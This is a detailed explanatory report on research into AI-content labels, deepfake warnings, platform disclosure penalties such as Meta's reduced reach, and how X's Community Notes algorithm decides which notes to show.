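With these figures, labelling does more harm than good when the platform catches fewer than about 17% of the false AI images. If the true spillover onto missed AI images is only 1.1 points, the threshold falls to about 11%. If the spillover is zero, labelling helps no matter how few of the images the platform catches.

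The calculation also assumes that the spillover stays the same however many labels a viewer sees. In the experiment, a quarter of the posts had a label. Someone who sees a label once a week may draw no conclusion from a post without one, in which case the bottom row is too pessimistic. The calculation treats all images as equally popular, too. If the three labelled images have a million views each and the missed ones a thousand each, the missed ones hardly matter.

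However, the example includes only AI images, which made up about 16% of the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues studied on X. At that rate, there might be around fifty conventional fakes, such as real photographs with false captions, for every ten false AI images.

An old photograph of a flood should never get an AI label, even if its caption gives yesterday's date. If belief in each of fifty such posts rose by 1.9 points, the total gain would be 95 points, more than three times what the labels removed from the AI images. Nobody has measured that figure, and the genuine photographs in the German experiment all showed real events. But the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that the labels would increase belief in such posts.

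### Influence that survives a warning

People may not disregard a video even when they accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with purpose-made videos. In one, a fictional council official, John Carter, seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. The researchers filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake version by swapping in another man's face. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

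Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the rest read nothing. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The table shows the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants. Those who saw the control version averaged −0.29.

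| Warning before the video | Deepfake version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real video. The specific warning removed about three-fifths of its influence, measured from the control group's rating. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. A third experiment tested a different kind of scandal with a video that AI had generated from scratch, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the fake confession.

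The right-hand column of the table shows the harm a false positive can do. A warning on the real confession made it much less convincing, so a corrupt official could benefit from a mistaken label. The equivalent drop in the third experiment, from 2.00 to 1.56, was small enough to be due to chance. The general reminder also made the real confession less convincing, even though it did not persuade people that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because these may encourage distrust of all video.

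The weakness of these experiments is that John Carter is fictional. Participants judged him from an invented video, which the warning then described as fake within the story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. The researchers saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they say they cannot rule it out. A warning about a real politician, whom viewers could look up, might work better.

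Written arguments may be even harder to discount. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion. Some participants read that the message came from an expert AI model, others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about its author.

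The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw an authorship label, 92% believed it, but the label made almost no difference to how much the message persuaded them. Support rose 0.11 points more in the AI-label group than in the group with no label. Given the margin of error, any reduction in support from the AI label was probably no more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by one with a human label.

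The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so this result does not show that AI labels fail to protect people from falsehoods. A sound argument is also no worse because a machine wrote it. But the result does suggest that a process label would do little to weaken an influence campaign that used AI to mass-produce plausible arguments, which might contain nothing that a fact-checker could call false.

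### The same correction from three sources

A platform can also vary who appears to be making the correction. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment comparing an AI label, a fact-check label and a Community Note. Each of the 1,018 participants, a representative sample of the Dutch population, saw one of ten AI-generated images. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five portrayed refugees negatively.

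The three interventions had nearly the same text. Each labeled the photo AI-made and the claim misleading, but one attributed this judgment to AI, one to independent fact-checkers and one to other users. The similar wording makes the comparison of sources fair, but it also makes the interventions less realistic. An ordinary AI label does not call a claim misleading, and a good Community Note explains what is wrong and links to evidence.

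On a seven-point scale, average belief in the false claim was 3.07 with no intervention, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the Community Note. Neither these differences nor those in the image's credibility were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that labels were ineffective overall.

That conclusion is too strong, because the Dutch experiment is compatible with labels having either a small effect or none. The differences were between 0.1 and 0.2 SD, similar to the 0.14 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found for the "AI-generated" label in their first experiment. With about 250 people in each group, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

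For the immigration images alone, the Community Note lowered belief from 3.31 to 2.56, a statistically significant drop. It reduced the images' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views and those with little trust in fact-checkers. These are the people an official correction might be least likely to reach. But this result comes from about half of the sample, and there was no similar effect for the climate images. It would need to be replicated before a platform used it to justify choosing notes over fact-checks.

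### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many respects that their results are hard to compare directly. The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Medium | Accurate items included? | What participants judged | Effect of the AI label or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Images | No | Belief in the claim | 0.14 SD lower in one experiment, about 0.23 in the other |
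| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Images | Yes, half | Whether the claim was true | Better on false claims with AI images, worse on true ones |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Images | Yes, half | Whether the event took place | 0.27 SD lower |
| Lin and Zhang | Text | Yes, half | Credibility | Lower for accurate posts, higher for false ones |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Video | Fictional story | Guilt | About three-fifths of the influence removed in one experiment |
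| Gallegos and colleagues | Text | Yes, all | Support for a policy | No detectable effect |
| Weikmann and colleagues | Images | No | Whether the event took place | About 0.1 SD lower, not significant |

A realistic picture is evidence that something happened, and an AI label directly undermines that evidence. A written argument depends less on its author, because readers can weigh the reasons for themselves. This may be why the label affected the German participants' views of pictures but not the American participants' views of policies.

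Labels had the most effect on judgements close to what they describe. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, labels as a whole lowered the credibility of the image by 0.34 SD, belief in the post's claim by 0.25 SD and intended sharing by 0.11 SD. An "AI-generated" label describes an image's origin. Readers must take a further step to conclude that the claim is false, and another to decide not to share the post.

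An experiment that uses only false posts cannot show whether a label helps people recognise falsehoods or makes them doubt everything, because both would lower belief. The share of accurate posts also affects how people use a label. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI images accompanied false claims half of the time, so treating the label as a sign of falsehood was no better than guessing. On a platform where most AI images are harmless, doing so would usually be wrong.

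**Wording and prominence.** The phrase "expert AI model" may have reassured readers as well as informing them. The deepfake warning appeared before the video, with an explanation of what a deepfake is. It was much harder to overlook than a small line of text under a picture, which probably helps explain its larger effect.

Labels can do little when people are already sceptical. In the Dutch study, even participants who saw no label rated the false claims only 3.07 out of 7 on average.

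The effects of labels may also change over time. The American participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues answered in 2023, when many people had little experience of generative AI. "AI-generated" may now suggest something more ordinary or more suspect, but these experiments can't show which because none of them retested the same people.

### What online surveys cannot show

Survey participants look at a post because they are paid to. Weikmann and colleagues kept each post on screen for at least 12 seconds, whereas people scrolling through a feed often spend only a few seconds on a post. Some participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues admitted that they had not noticed the label at first, and far more people would miss it on a phone.

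Survey questions can also change how people think. Someone asked to rate whether an event took place will start looking for reasons to doubt it and may use the label as one, whereas someone who sees the same post while scrolling may never consider whether the event happened.

The test posts leave out much of what people rely on. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and removed the like and comment counts so that only the label would vary. This is good experimental practice, but in a real feed the post might come from a friend or have 200,000 likes, and either could outweigh a label. The post might also appear several times in one evening, with only one copy labeled.

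The long-term effects of AI labels are also unknown. People may stop noticing labels once they see them every day, as they do with cookie banners. They may instead learn which labels to trust, or lose faith in all of them after a few obvious mistakes.

Finally, the sharing results are based on what people said they would do. Their answers are probably related to what they actually do, but people may not want to admit to a researcher that they would share a post labelled as fake. Their answers also don't reflect the effect of the platform's software, which decides how many people see a post. Measuring that effect requires data from real feeds, such as the engagement figures researchers have collected for AI-labelled videos on TikTok and for posts with Community Notes on X.

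## Disclosure rules and reduced reach

The person who uploads a post usually knows whether AI made it, so self-disclosure would be the simplest way to label AI content if everyone answered honestly. But viewers may respond less warmly to a labelled post, which gives even well-meaning creators a reason not to disclose. Platforms try to counter this by making the penalty for hiding AI use worse than the effect of a label. Since December 2026, Meta's main penalty has been reduced reach.

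### What a label costs the creator

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), a study by three marketing researchers at the University of Southern California, provides the best evidence from a real platform. It compares responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring AI disclosure. The later version covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary by Science Says. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes, and their combined engagement, including comments and shares, was 7% lower.

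Creators choose when to use AI and when to disclose it, so labelled posts may differ from others in ways unrelated to the label. For example, a creator might turn to AI on a busy day and also write a duller caption. To isolate the label's effect, Carney and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments. Disclosure lowered engagement in these experiments too. Participants thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort, and they felt 14.5% less connected to the creator. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the drop.

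The researchers attribute the drop to the label weakening viewers' one-sided bond with a creator, which psychologists call a parasocial connection. The drop disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to take effort, such as Photoshop's neural filters. A label therefore probably hurts a travel vlogger more than an anonymous page of animal clips. It may not hurt an account whose followers already expect AI, a case the study did not cover.

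Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found much larger effects in two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. Participants saw Instagram profiles with posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. An emotional post might show a travel influencer's sunset, and a rational one might explain a product feature. Sørensen's article from Copenhagen Business School, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the approximate falls in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label.

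| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Rational | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The fall was about 13 points smaller when participants learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced an emotional post. Delaying the disclosure made no difference for fully AI-generated posts.

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels did not significantly change how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share an image. The researchers showed 911 people eight images laid out like social media posts. One group saw no labels, and each of the other ten groups saw its own label design on all eight images. Participants rated their likelihood of taking each action from 1 to 5. The labels did make people more inclined to believe that AI had made the images.

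That experiment was unlikely to detect a loss. Without labels, the average rating for liking an image was about 1.7, close to the bottom of the scale. An 8% cut in the part of that score above 1 would be about 0.05 points, too small a change to detect with a control group of some 80 people. The participants also had no existing tie to whoever had posted the images, so if labels do their damage by weakening a bond with a creator, the experiment would have shown little of it.

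The Copenhagen experiments probably err in the opposite direction. They compared AI labels with a "human-created" label, which ordinary posts don't carry, and they measured feelings as well as intended likes and shares. Participants also had ample opportunity to notice the labels. Wessel, one of the researchers, told Sørensen that many platforms make their labels easy to overlook. He said that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels. The TikTok figure averages over people who saw the label and people who scrolled past it.

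The effect of disclosure also depends on the audience. In a randomised field experiment with computer-generated influencers, Wang, Jung and Bapna (2025) found that disclosure generally provoked negative feelings, but the effect reversed among people who had interacted with such influencers before (*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*). In advertising, where few viewers expect a personal bond, the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found no fall in any performance measure, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

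For a creator with a following, 7 to 8% is the most useful estimate because it comes from behavior on a real platform. The figure would probably rise if TikTok made its labels more noticeable. Platforms face a trade-off because the labels that inform viewers best also give creators the strongest reason to avoid them. Longer explanations may be an exception. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a small experiment with 105 participants, more detailed labels seemed more transparent to users and did not affect engagement.

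### Meta's penalty for hiding AI use

Before December 2026, Meta's help page warned only that there "may be penalties" for a missing label. On 2 December, Meta set out what they were for realistic images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). It works in stages:

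1. **Warning.** Instagram alerts creators as they publish if it finds a watermark or another sign of AI tools in the file, according to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026).
2. **Limited reach.** If Meta detects realistic AI content without the required label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post beyond the account's own followers.
3. **Restoration.** The creator can make the post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing the AI use, or can ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake. Harrison Dupré quotes this part of Meta's announcement.
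4. **Account penalty.** Meta stops recommending accounts that keep posting undisclosed AI content. On Facebook, the restrictions can cover a whole profile or Page, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*.

Facebook also limits the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person but lack the new "AI-generated Page" tag. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects more false positives as enforcement grows. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese photo and video platform, had introduced its own limits in February 2026.

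Losing recommendations hurts some creators much more than others. A comedian whose videos mostly reach strangers could lose most of her audience, while a local bakery that posts for its regular customers would lose few viewers.

Meta applies this penalty for a missing label, whether or not the post is true. If the woman with the bridge video turns on the AI label, she has complied with the disclosure rule, and Meta can stop recommending the video only under its rules on deceptive content.

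### One creator's choice in numbers

Suppose a creator expects 100,000 views for an AI-made video and a label would reduce that number by 8%. The 8% is only a plausible stand-in, because the TikTok study measured likes rather than views. Suppose also that the platform detects undisclosed AI use one time in three. Roughly that share of deepfakes carried labels in the search by Rijsbosch and colleagues, although creators had added some of those labels themselves.

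If a creator discloses her AI use, she gets 92,000 views. If she hides it, she keeps all 100,000 two times out of three and is penalized one time out of three, so her average loss is a third of the penalty. Disclosure is the better choice only if that loss is more than 8,000 views, which requires a penalty of more than 24,000 views, or 24% of her reach.

In general, the smallest penalty that works is the cost of the label divided by the chance of being caught.

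| Cost of the label | Caught 1 time in 10 | Caught 1 time in 3 | Caught 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of reach | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| 8% of reach | 80% | 24% | 16% |
| 25% of reach | 250% | 75% | 50% |

A post can't lose more than 100% of its views, so no penalty on a single post could reach the 250% in the bottom row. The platform would have to threaten to penalize the creator's other posts as well.

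Meta's limit can easily cut views by more than 24%. If 60% of the creator's views come from recommendations and Meta catches the video at once, she loses 60,000 views. If Meta catches it after three-quarters of the views have arrived, she loses only 15,000, and hiding was the better choice. A video on a news event can collect most of its views within days, so detection has to be fast as well as accurate.

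The option to restore a post also reduces the penalty. A creator can leave the label off, wait to see whether Meta notices, and disclose only if it does. She then loses 8,000 views to the label, plus whatever she lost while the limit was in place. For the total to reach 24,000, she must lose at least 16,000 views to the limit, and she may lose far fewer if she responds within the hour.

Meta's account penalty closes much of this gap. Someone who posts ten undisclosed AI videos a month, each with a one-in-three chance of detection, has about a 90% chance of being caught at least twice. If Meta treats that as repeated non-disclosure, she risks losing recommendations for everything she posts, a much larger loss than the 8% she was trying to avoid.

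The 90% figure assumes that each video's chance of detection is independent of the others. But a platform may recognise one tool's output every time and miss another's almost every time. In March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled all the images and videos it tested from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. A creator who learns which tools' output a platform misses can keep hiding AI use with little risk of detection.

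### When a disclosure rule pays the platform

A platform must also decide whether enforcing disclosure is worthwhile. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) study this with a mathematical model of a platform, its creators and its viewers in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* The platform first chooses whether to require disclosure and how large a penalty to set. Each creator then makes one post, either without AI, with AI and a label, or with AI and no label. Finally, viewers respond to what they see.

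A human-made post has a quality of 1 in the model, and an AI-made post has a quality of *v*, which can be higher or lower. AI is always cheaper to use. Viewers value a labelled AI post at only a fraction *f* of its quality, and this fraction varies from one kind of content to another. The platform's software classifies a post correctly with probability β, which is always above one half. If the software catches a hidden AI post, the platform labels it and deducts a penalty *p*, and viewers mark the post down again by a trust factor *k*. Before the platform's commission and the cost of production, an AI post earns:

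- **with disclosure:** *fv*
- **without disclosure:** (1 − β)*v* + β(*fkv* − *p*)

Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8 in their illustrations. With these values, and if AI content is as good as human work (*v* = 1), a creator who loses 8% from the label (*f* = 0.92) earns 0.92 by disclosing and about 0.84 by hiding AI use, even if the platform sets no penalty. The risk of losing viewers' trust is enough to make this creator disclose. Creators whose audiences dislike AI more, with *f* below about 0.77, would still rather hide it.

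The loss of trust matters even at the lower detection rate of one in three, which is outside the model's range. A caught post would keep 0.92 × 0.8, or about 74%, of its value, a loss of 26% that is just above the 24% threshold. However, the 0.8 is illustrative, not measured, and viewers can punish concealment only if they can tell a label the creator chose from one the platform imposed.

Requiring disclosure increases the platform's profit only when both the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are moderate. In that range, the rule discourages AI use mainly by creators whose audiences dislike it, which raises engagement overall. If AI content is poor, the rule suppresses it but doesn't gain the platform enough engagement. If AI content is very good, labels put viewers off posts they would otherwise have enjoyed.

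The most profitable penalty changes as AI improves. It starts high enough to stop all concealment, then falls to a level that allows some, and finally drops to zero. Once AI content is valuable enough, more accurate detection reduces the platform's profit because it leads to more labels. A profit-seeking platform would then have little reason to improve its detector.

Creators as a group earn less under a disclosure rule, even when the platform earns more. The rule always reduces the amount of unlabeled AI content viewers see. But it raises the average quality of posts only if AI content is worse than human work, and lowers it if AI content is better.

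"Quality" here means the power to attract engagement, so a gripping fake counts as good content. The model leaves out legal duties and the harm from false claims. It also assumes that genuine creators can correct a wrong label through a free appeal that always succeeds. In the model, a platform eventually relaxes its penalties as AI tools improve, but Meta has tightened its own. The model's omissions may explain this difference, or viewers may still value AI content less than human work.

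### Creators who intend to deceive

An ordinary creator has followers, perhaps an income, and a reputation that took years to build. Under Meta's rule, a creator who doesn't disclose risks these for a few per cent more engagement, so most such creators should find it sensible to disclose.

The woman with the bridge video wants people to believe that the bridge fell this morning, so a label could take away much more than 8% of what she hopes to gain. If it took away half, a one-in-three chance of being caught would require a penalty of 150% of her reach, which is more than a single post can lose. She can also lower her chance of being caught by stripping the file's metadata or choosing a tool that the platform seldom recognises. If the chance fell to one in ten, the required penalty would rise to 500%.

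The account penalty does not fill the gap, because she can discard the account. It costs her only the trouble of opening another.

Throwaway accounts have few followers, so nearly all their views come from recommendations, and a video that Meta catches in its first minutes will reach almost nobody. Reduced reach can therefore stop deceivers as effectively as removal, but only if detection is quick, and deceivers have more reason than anyone to evade it. The implied authenticity effect could also make their unlabelled posts slightly more believable as other creators label their own.

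If Meta does catch the video, she can accept the "AI content" label and make it eligible for recommendation again, but the false caption, "Collapsed this morning", would still be there.

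## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

A Community Note can correct the caption, which AI labels and disclosure rules don't do. Under the bridge video, a volunteer could write that the bridge is open to traffic, link to a live camera and add that AI made the footage. Most users will see that note only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful, including volunteers who usually disagree with one another. X publishes the code and data used to make this decision, so outsiders can study it much more closely than they can study any platform's AI labels.

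### From volunteer to proposed note

Almost anyone can join Community Notes. In 2022, when the program was called Birdwatch, Twitter required a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. Their rating score starts at zero and rises when their ratings match a note's final status of Helpful or Not Helpful. At five, they can start writing notes. Writers whose notes repeatedly end up as Not Helpful can temporarily lose the ability to write them. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in different languages, contributors who reach "Top Writer" status can also write notes about an image or video and see which posts users want a note on.

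A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0.

Raters are not a random sample of users. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff set out the scoring method, reports that contributors mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally. People who followed a post's author were therefore more likely to rate notes on it, so a popular conspiracy account's followers help to judge the corrections to its posts.

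X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but ratings and active users had been roughly flat for two years, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

### The scoring rule

Birdwatch first used a simple vote in which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A coordinated group or the larger of two political camps could abuse that rule. In March 2022 Twitter replaced it with a bridging algorithm, which shows a note only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which promised that notes would need support from people with "different points of view".

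The algorithm tries to predict every rating that every contributor has given:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

The overall mean measures how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept measures how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater factor represents the rater's viewpoint as a number, and the note factor places the note on the same scale. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

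The software sets the factors to the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways therefore end up with factors of opposite sign. Meta gives its own contributors a similar explanation of how it infers that people hold different views.

In the published version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 becomes Helpful and appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below becomes Not Helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

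For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.2, the raters fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1, and nobody is unusually generous. Everyone in the first camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the second rates it 0. The formula has to satisfy two equations:

- 0.2 + intercept + note factor = 1
- 0.2 + intercept − note factor = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. Subtracting them gives a note factor of 0.5, which means the note strongly appeals to one side.

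If the second camp gives another note an average of 0.8, with six in ten people choosing Helpful and the rest Somewhat Helpful, the intercept is 0.7. The note factor is only 0.1, so X shows the note.

The size of each camp does not affect the intercept in this example. If 90 of the 100 raters belonged to the first camp, the first note would have 90% support and would have passed the old 84% rule, but its intercept under the bridging formula would still be 0.3.

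### Why a good note can wait for ratings

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that keeps a few ratings from having too much effect on the results. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts five times as heavy as the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03). The software therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising a note's helpfulness score.

Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that X's current settings treat each note as if it began with about nine extra ratings that found nothing helpful in it, which real ratings have to outweigh. The following results apply that finding to the example above, with equal numbers of raters from each camp and full support from the first.

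| Second camp's average rating | Intercept without the penalty | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Never reaches it |
| 0 | 0.30 | Never reaches it |

A lukewarm response from the second camp can therefore be enough, but only on a post that attracts a lot of raters.

An extra Helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose the formula predicts a rating of 0.7 from someone before accounting for the note's own quality. If she rates the note Helpful, which counts as 1, only the remaining 0.3 counts toward the note. That is below the 0.40 threshold, so her rating lowers the score of a borderline note.

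Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had passed the original model's other tests and lacked only a high enough intercept. About a third of them (178,783) would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings, because 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. On notes from November 2025 to August 2026, that rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X showed. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and 85.8% of their verdicts on the added notes were "helpful", against 86.5% for the notes that only X's system published. The drawback is that five colluding accounts could push through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from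 4.0% now, although a single account could block only 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%.

### From score to screen

The 0.40 threshold still applies, according to Laprevotte, but X has added conditions. The note factor must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would also exclude the first note in the example, and Helpful ratings must outnumber Not Helpful ratings by a minimum margin. Since November 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the original model has evaluated them.

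X also restricts whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, the software scored every note once, dropped raters who had agreed with fewer than two-thirds of the verdicts, and scored the notes again. Together with a similar test for note writers, this removed roughly half of all raters. Social Media Today reports that since May 2025, X has also looked for contributors who rate in suspiciously similar ways and counted their ratings as one person's.

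The software recalculates the scores every hour. When a note passes, X holds it for another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it to everyone. X had earlier said that notes could appear less than 20 minutes after a post, according to Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with 'lightning notes'*. The hold alone is longer than that, so the fastest notes now probably take closer to an hour.

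People can keep rating a note after it appears, and its status can change until X locks it two weeks after its creation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2% of notes disappeared after being shown. Once a note was visible, contributors who usually agreed with its writer rated it up and those who usually disagreed rated it down. Notes on health, politics and influential accounts were the most likely to disappear. If raters are reacting to the writer's side as well as to the facts, a note can disappear without anyone finding an error in it.

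A post's author can ask for additional review of a note. The note does not affect whether the post stays up, because X removes or labels a post only if it breaks the platform's rules.

### One note, many copies

The same fake can appear in many posts, and a note on one doesn't help people who see another. A writer can therefore mark a note as being about the image, and X then shows it on every post that its system recognises as containing the same image, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. X later extended this to videos and named AI-generated videos as one of its uses, according to Social Media Today. A note saying that AI made the footage in the bridge video will be correct wherever the video appears, whatever the caption.

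The matching can miss copies. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts with debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas conflict and found images that had a note on one post but not on another. The matching also can't link a note to a newly generated fake of the same event. If someone generated a second video showing the same bridge collapse from a different angle, volunteers would have to start again with a new note.

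One answer would be to match claims instead of files. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 written claims that had received Helpful notes on X. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. For 438 of those posts, the note on X was already Helpful when the Bluesky post appeared, so a reader could have seen the correction immediately. Software that found the posts automatically was right about 73% of the time, so a person would need to check its matches to keep notes off the wrong posts.

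### How many notes appear, and how late

About nine out of ten proposed notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues counted 437,396 proposed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, of which 43,782 (10.0%) were displayed. Laprevotte's figures for late 2025 to August 2026 come to 10.7%. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) reported that 6% of German-language notes were displayed.

Many notes are rightly hidden, since people also submit opinions, jokes and duplicates. The share of posts that end up with a visible note is more informative than the share of notes shown, but it is hardly higher. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

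The notes that do appear are late. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post typically receives half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. Laprevotte cites earlier studies finding that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happens before its note becomes visible. Other estimates include a median of 19 hours for German notes and an average of 26 hours overall. Fortune (2025) reported an average of 14 days, from a study by the research group DDIA. A few notes on old posts can inflate an average, so the medians are a better guide to the typical delay.

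### AI-made posts

CONVEX, a dataset Chrysidis and colleagues built from notes on X, shows how the process differs for AI-made images and videos. Delays matter more for these posts because they go viral more often than others. For each type of media, the researchers recorded the median time until someone proposed a note, the share of posts where at least one note reached a verdict (Helpful or Not Helpful), and how many notes it took to reach the first verdict.

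| Media | Hours to first proposed note | Posts where a note reached a verdict | Notes rated Helpful | Notes needed for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: real, misleading context | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% | 1.47 |
| Images: edited | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% | 1.42 |
| Images: AI-generated | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% | 1.41 |
| Videos: real, misleading context | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% | 1.41 |
| Videos: edited | 9.8 | 29.9% | 71.2% | 1.40 |
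| Videos: AI-generated | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% | 1.26 |

Volunteers take about two hours longer to propose a note on AI-made media than on genuine media in a misleading context. They may not notice at first that the media is fake, or they may not care much. Since such posts attract likes more than arguments, the replies may also contain fewer objections to alert a note writer.

Once someone has proposed a note, raters agree more readily when the post is AI-made, at least for video. The researchers say that AI-made content reaches consensus "more quickly", but they measured the number of notes needed, not the hours. For images, the results for AI-made and edited posts are nearly the same, with a slightly higher Helpful share for edited ones.

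The Helpful column must refer only to notes that reached a verdict, because otherwise its figures would contradict the low share of notes that appear at all. Multiplying it by the share of posts with a verdict gives a rough estimate of how many posts show a note. About 29% of the AI-made videos and 21% of the AI-made images do, compared with 21% of the genuine videos and 19% of the genuine images used in a misleading context. Volunteers had already written notes on all of these posts, but most still show no correction.

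Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree about AI-made media because it contains visible flaws and because writers can cite outside tools as evidence. Some of that evidence is weak. About 9% of notes on AI-made images and 12% of notes on AI-made videos mention a specific AI system, most often Grok, X's own chatbot, and many link to a chatbot's answer. In the study's test of detectors, Grok wrongly flagged 21% of genuine images. Raters from both camps could agree on a note because they trust the same wrong answer from a chatbot.

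### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce community notes. Meta started from X's open-source algorithm but doesn't publish its own version. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can have up to 500 characters, compared with 280 on X, and must link to a source. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes 6% of proposed notes.

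The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote in the United States under this system. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, written for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 Helpful notes from 4 October to 3 November. Meta's public page lists only about 40 recent notes, but Mantzarlis found that it draws on a fuller data feed. A language model classified 1,669 of the collected notes, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked a 5% sample and agreed with the model 90% of the time.

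Some of the political notes corrected claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many notes added unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts. A rule based on agreement can let these through, because people on both sides may find a harmless remark helpful.

Meta told Indicator that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. X published about 310 a day worldwide in the period that Laprevotte studied, so Meta's American program is not small by comparison. However, Meta's feed contains only notes that passed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many accurate notes about the election failed or how long the others took to pass. The Oversight Board said in March that Meta had promised data comparable to X's.

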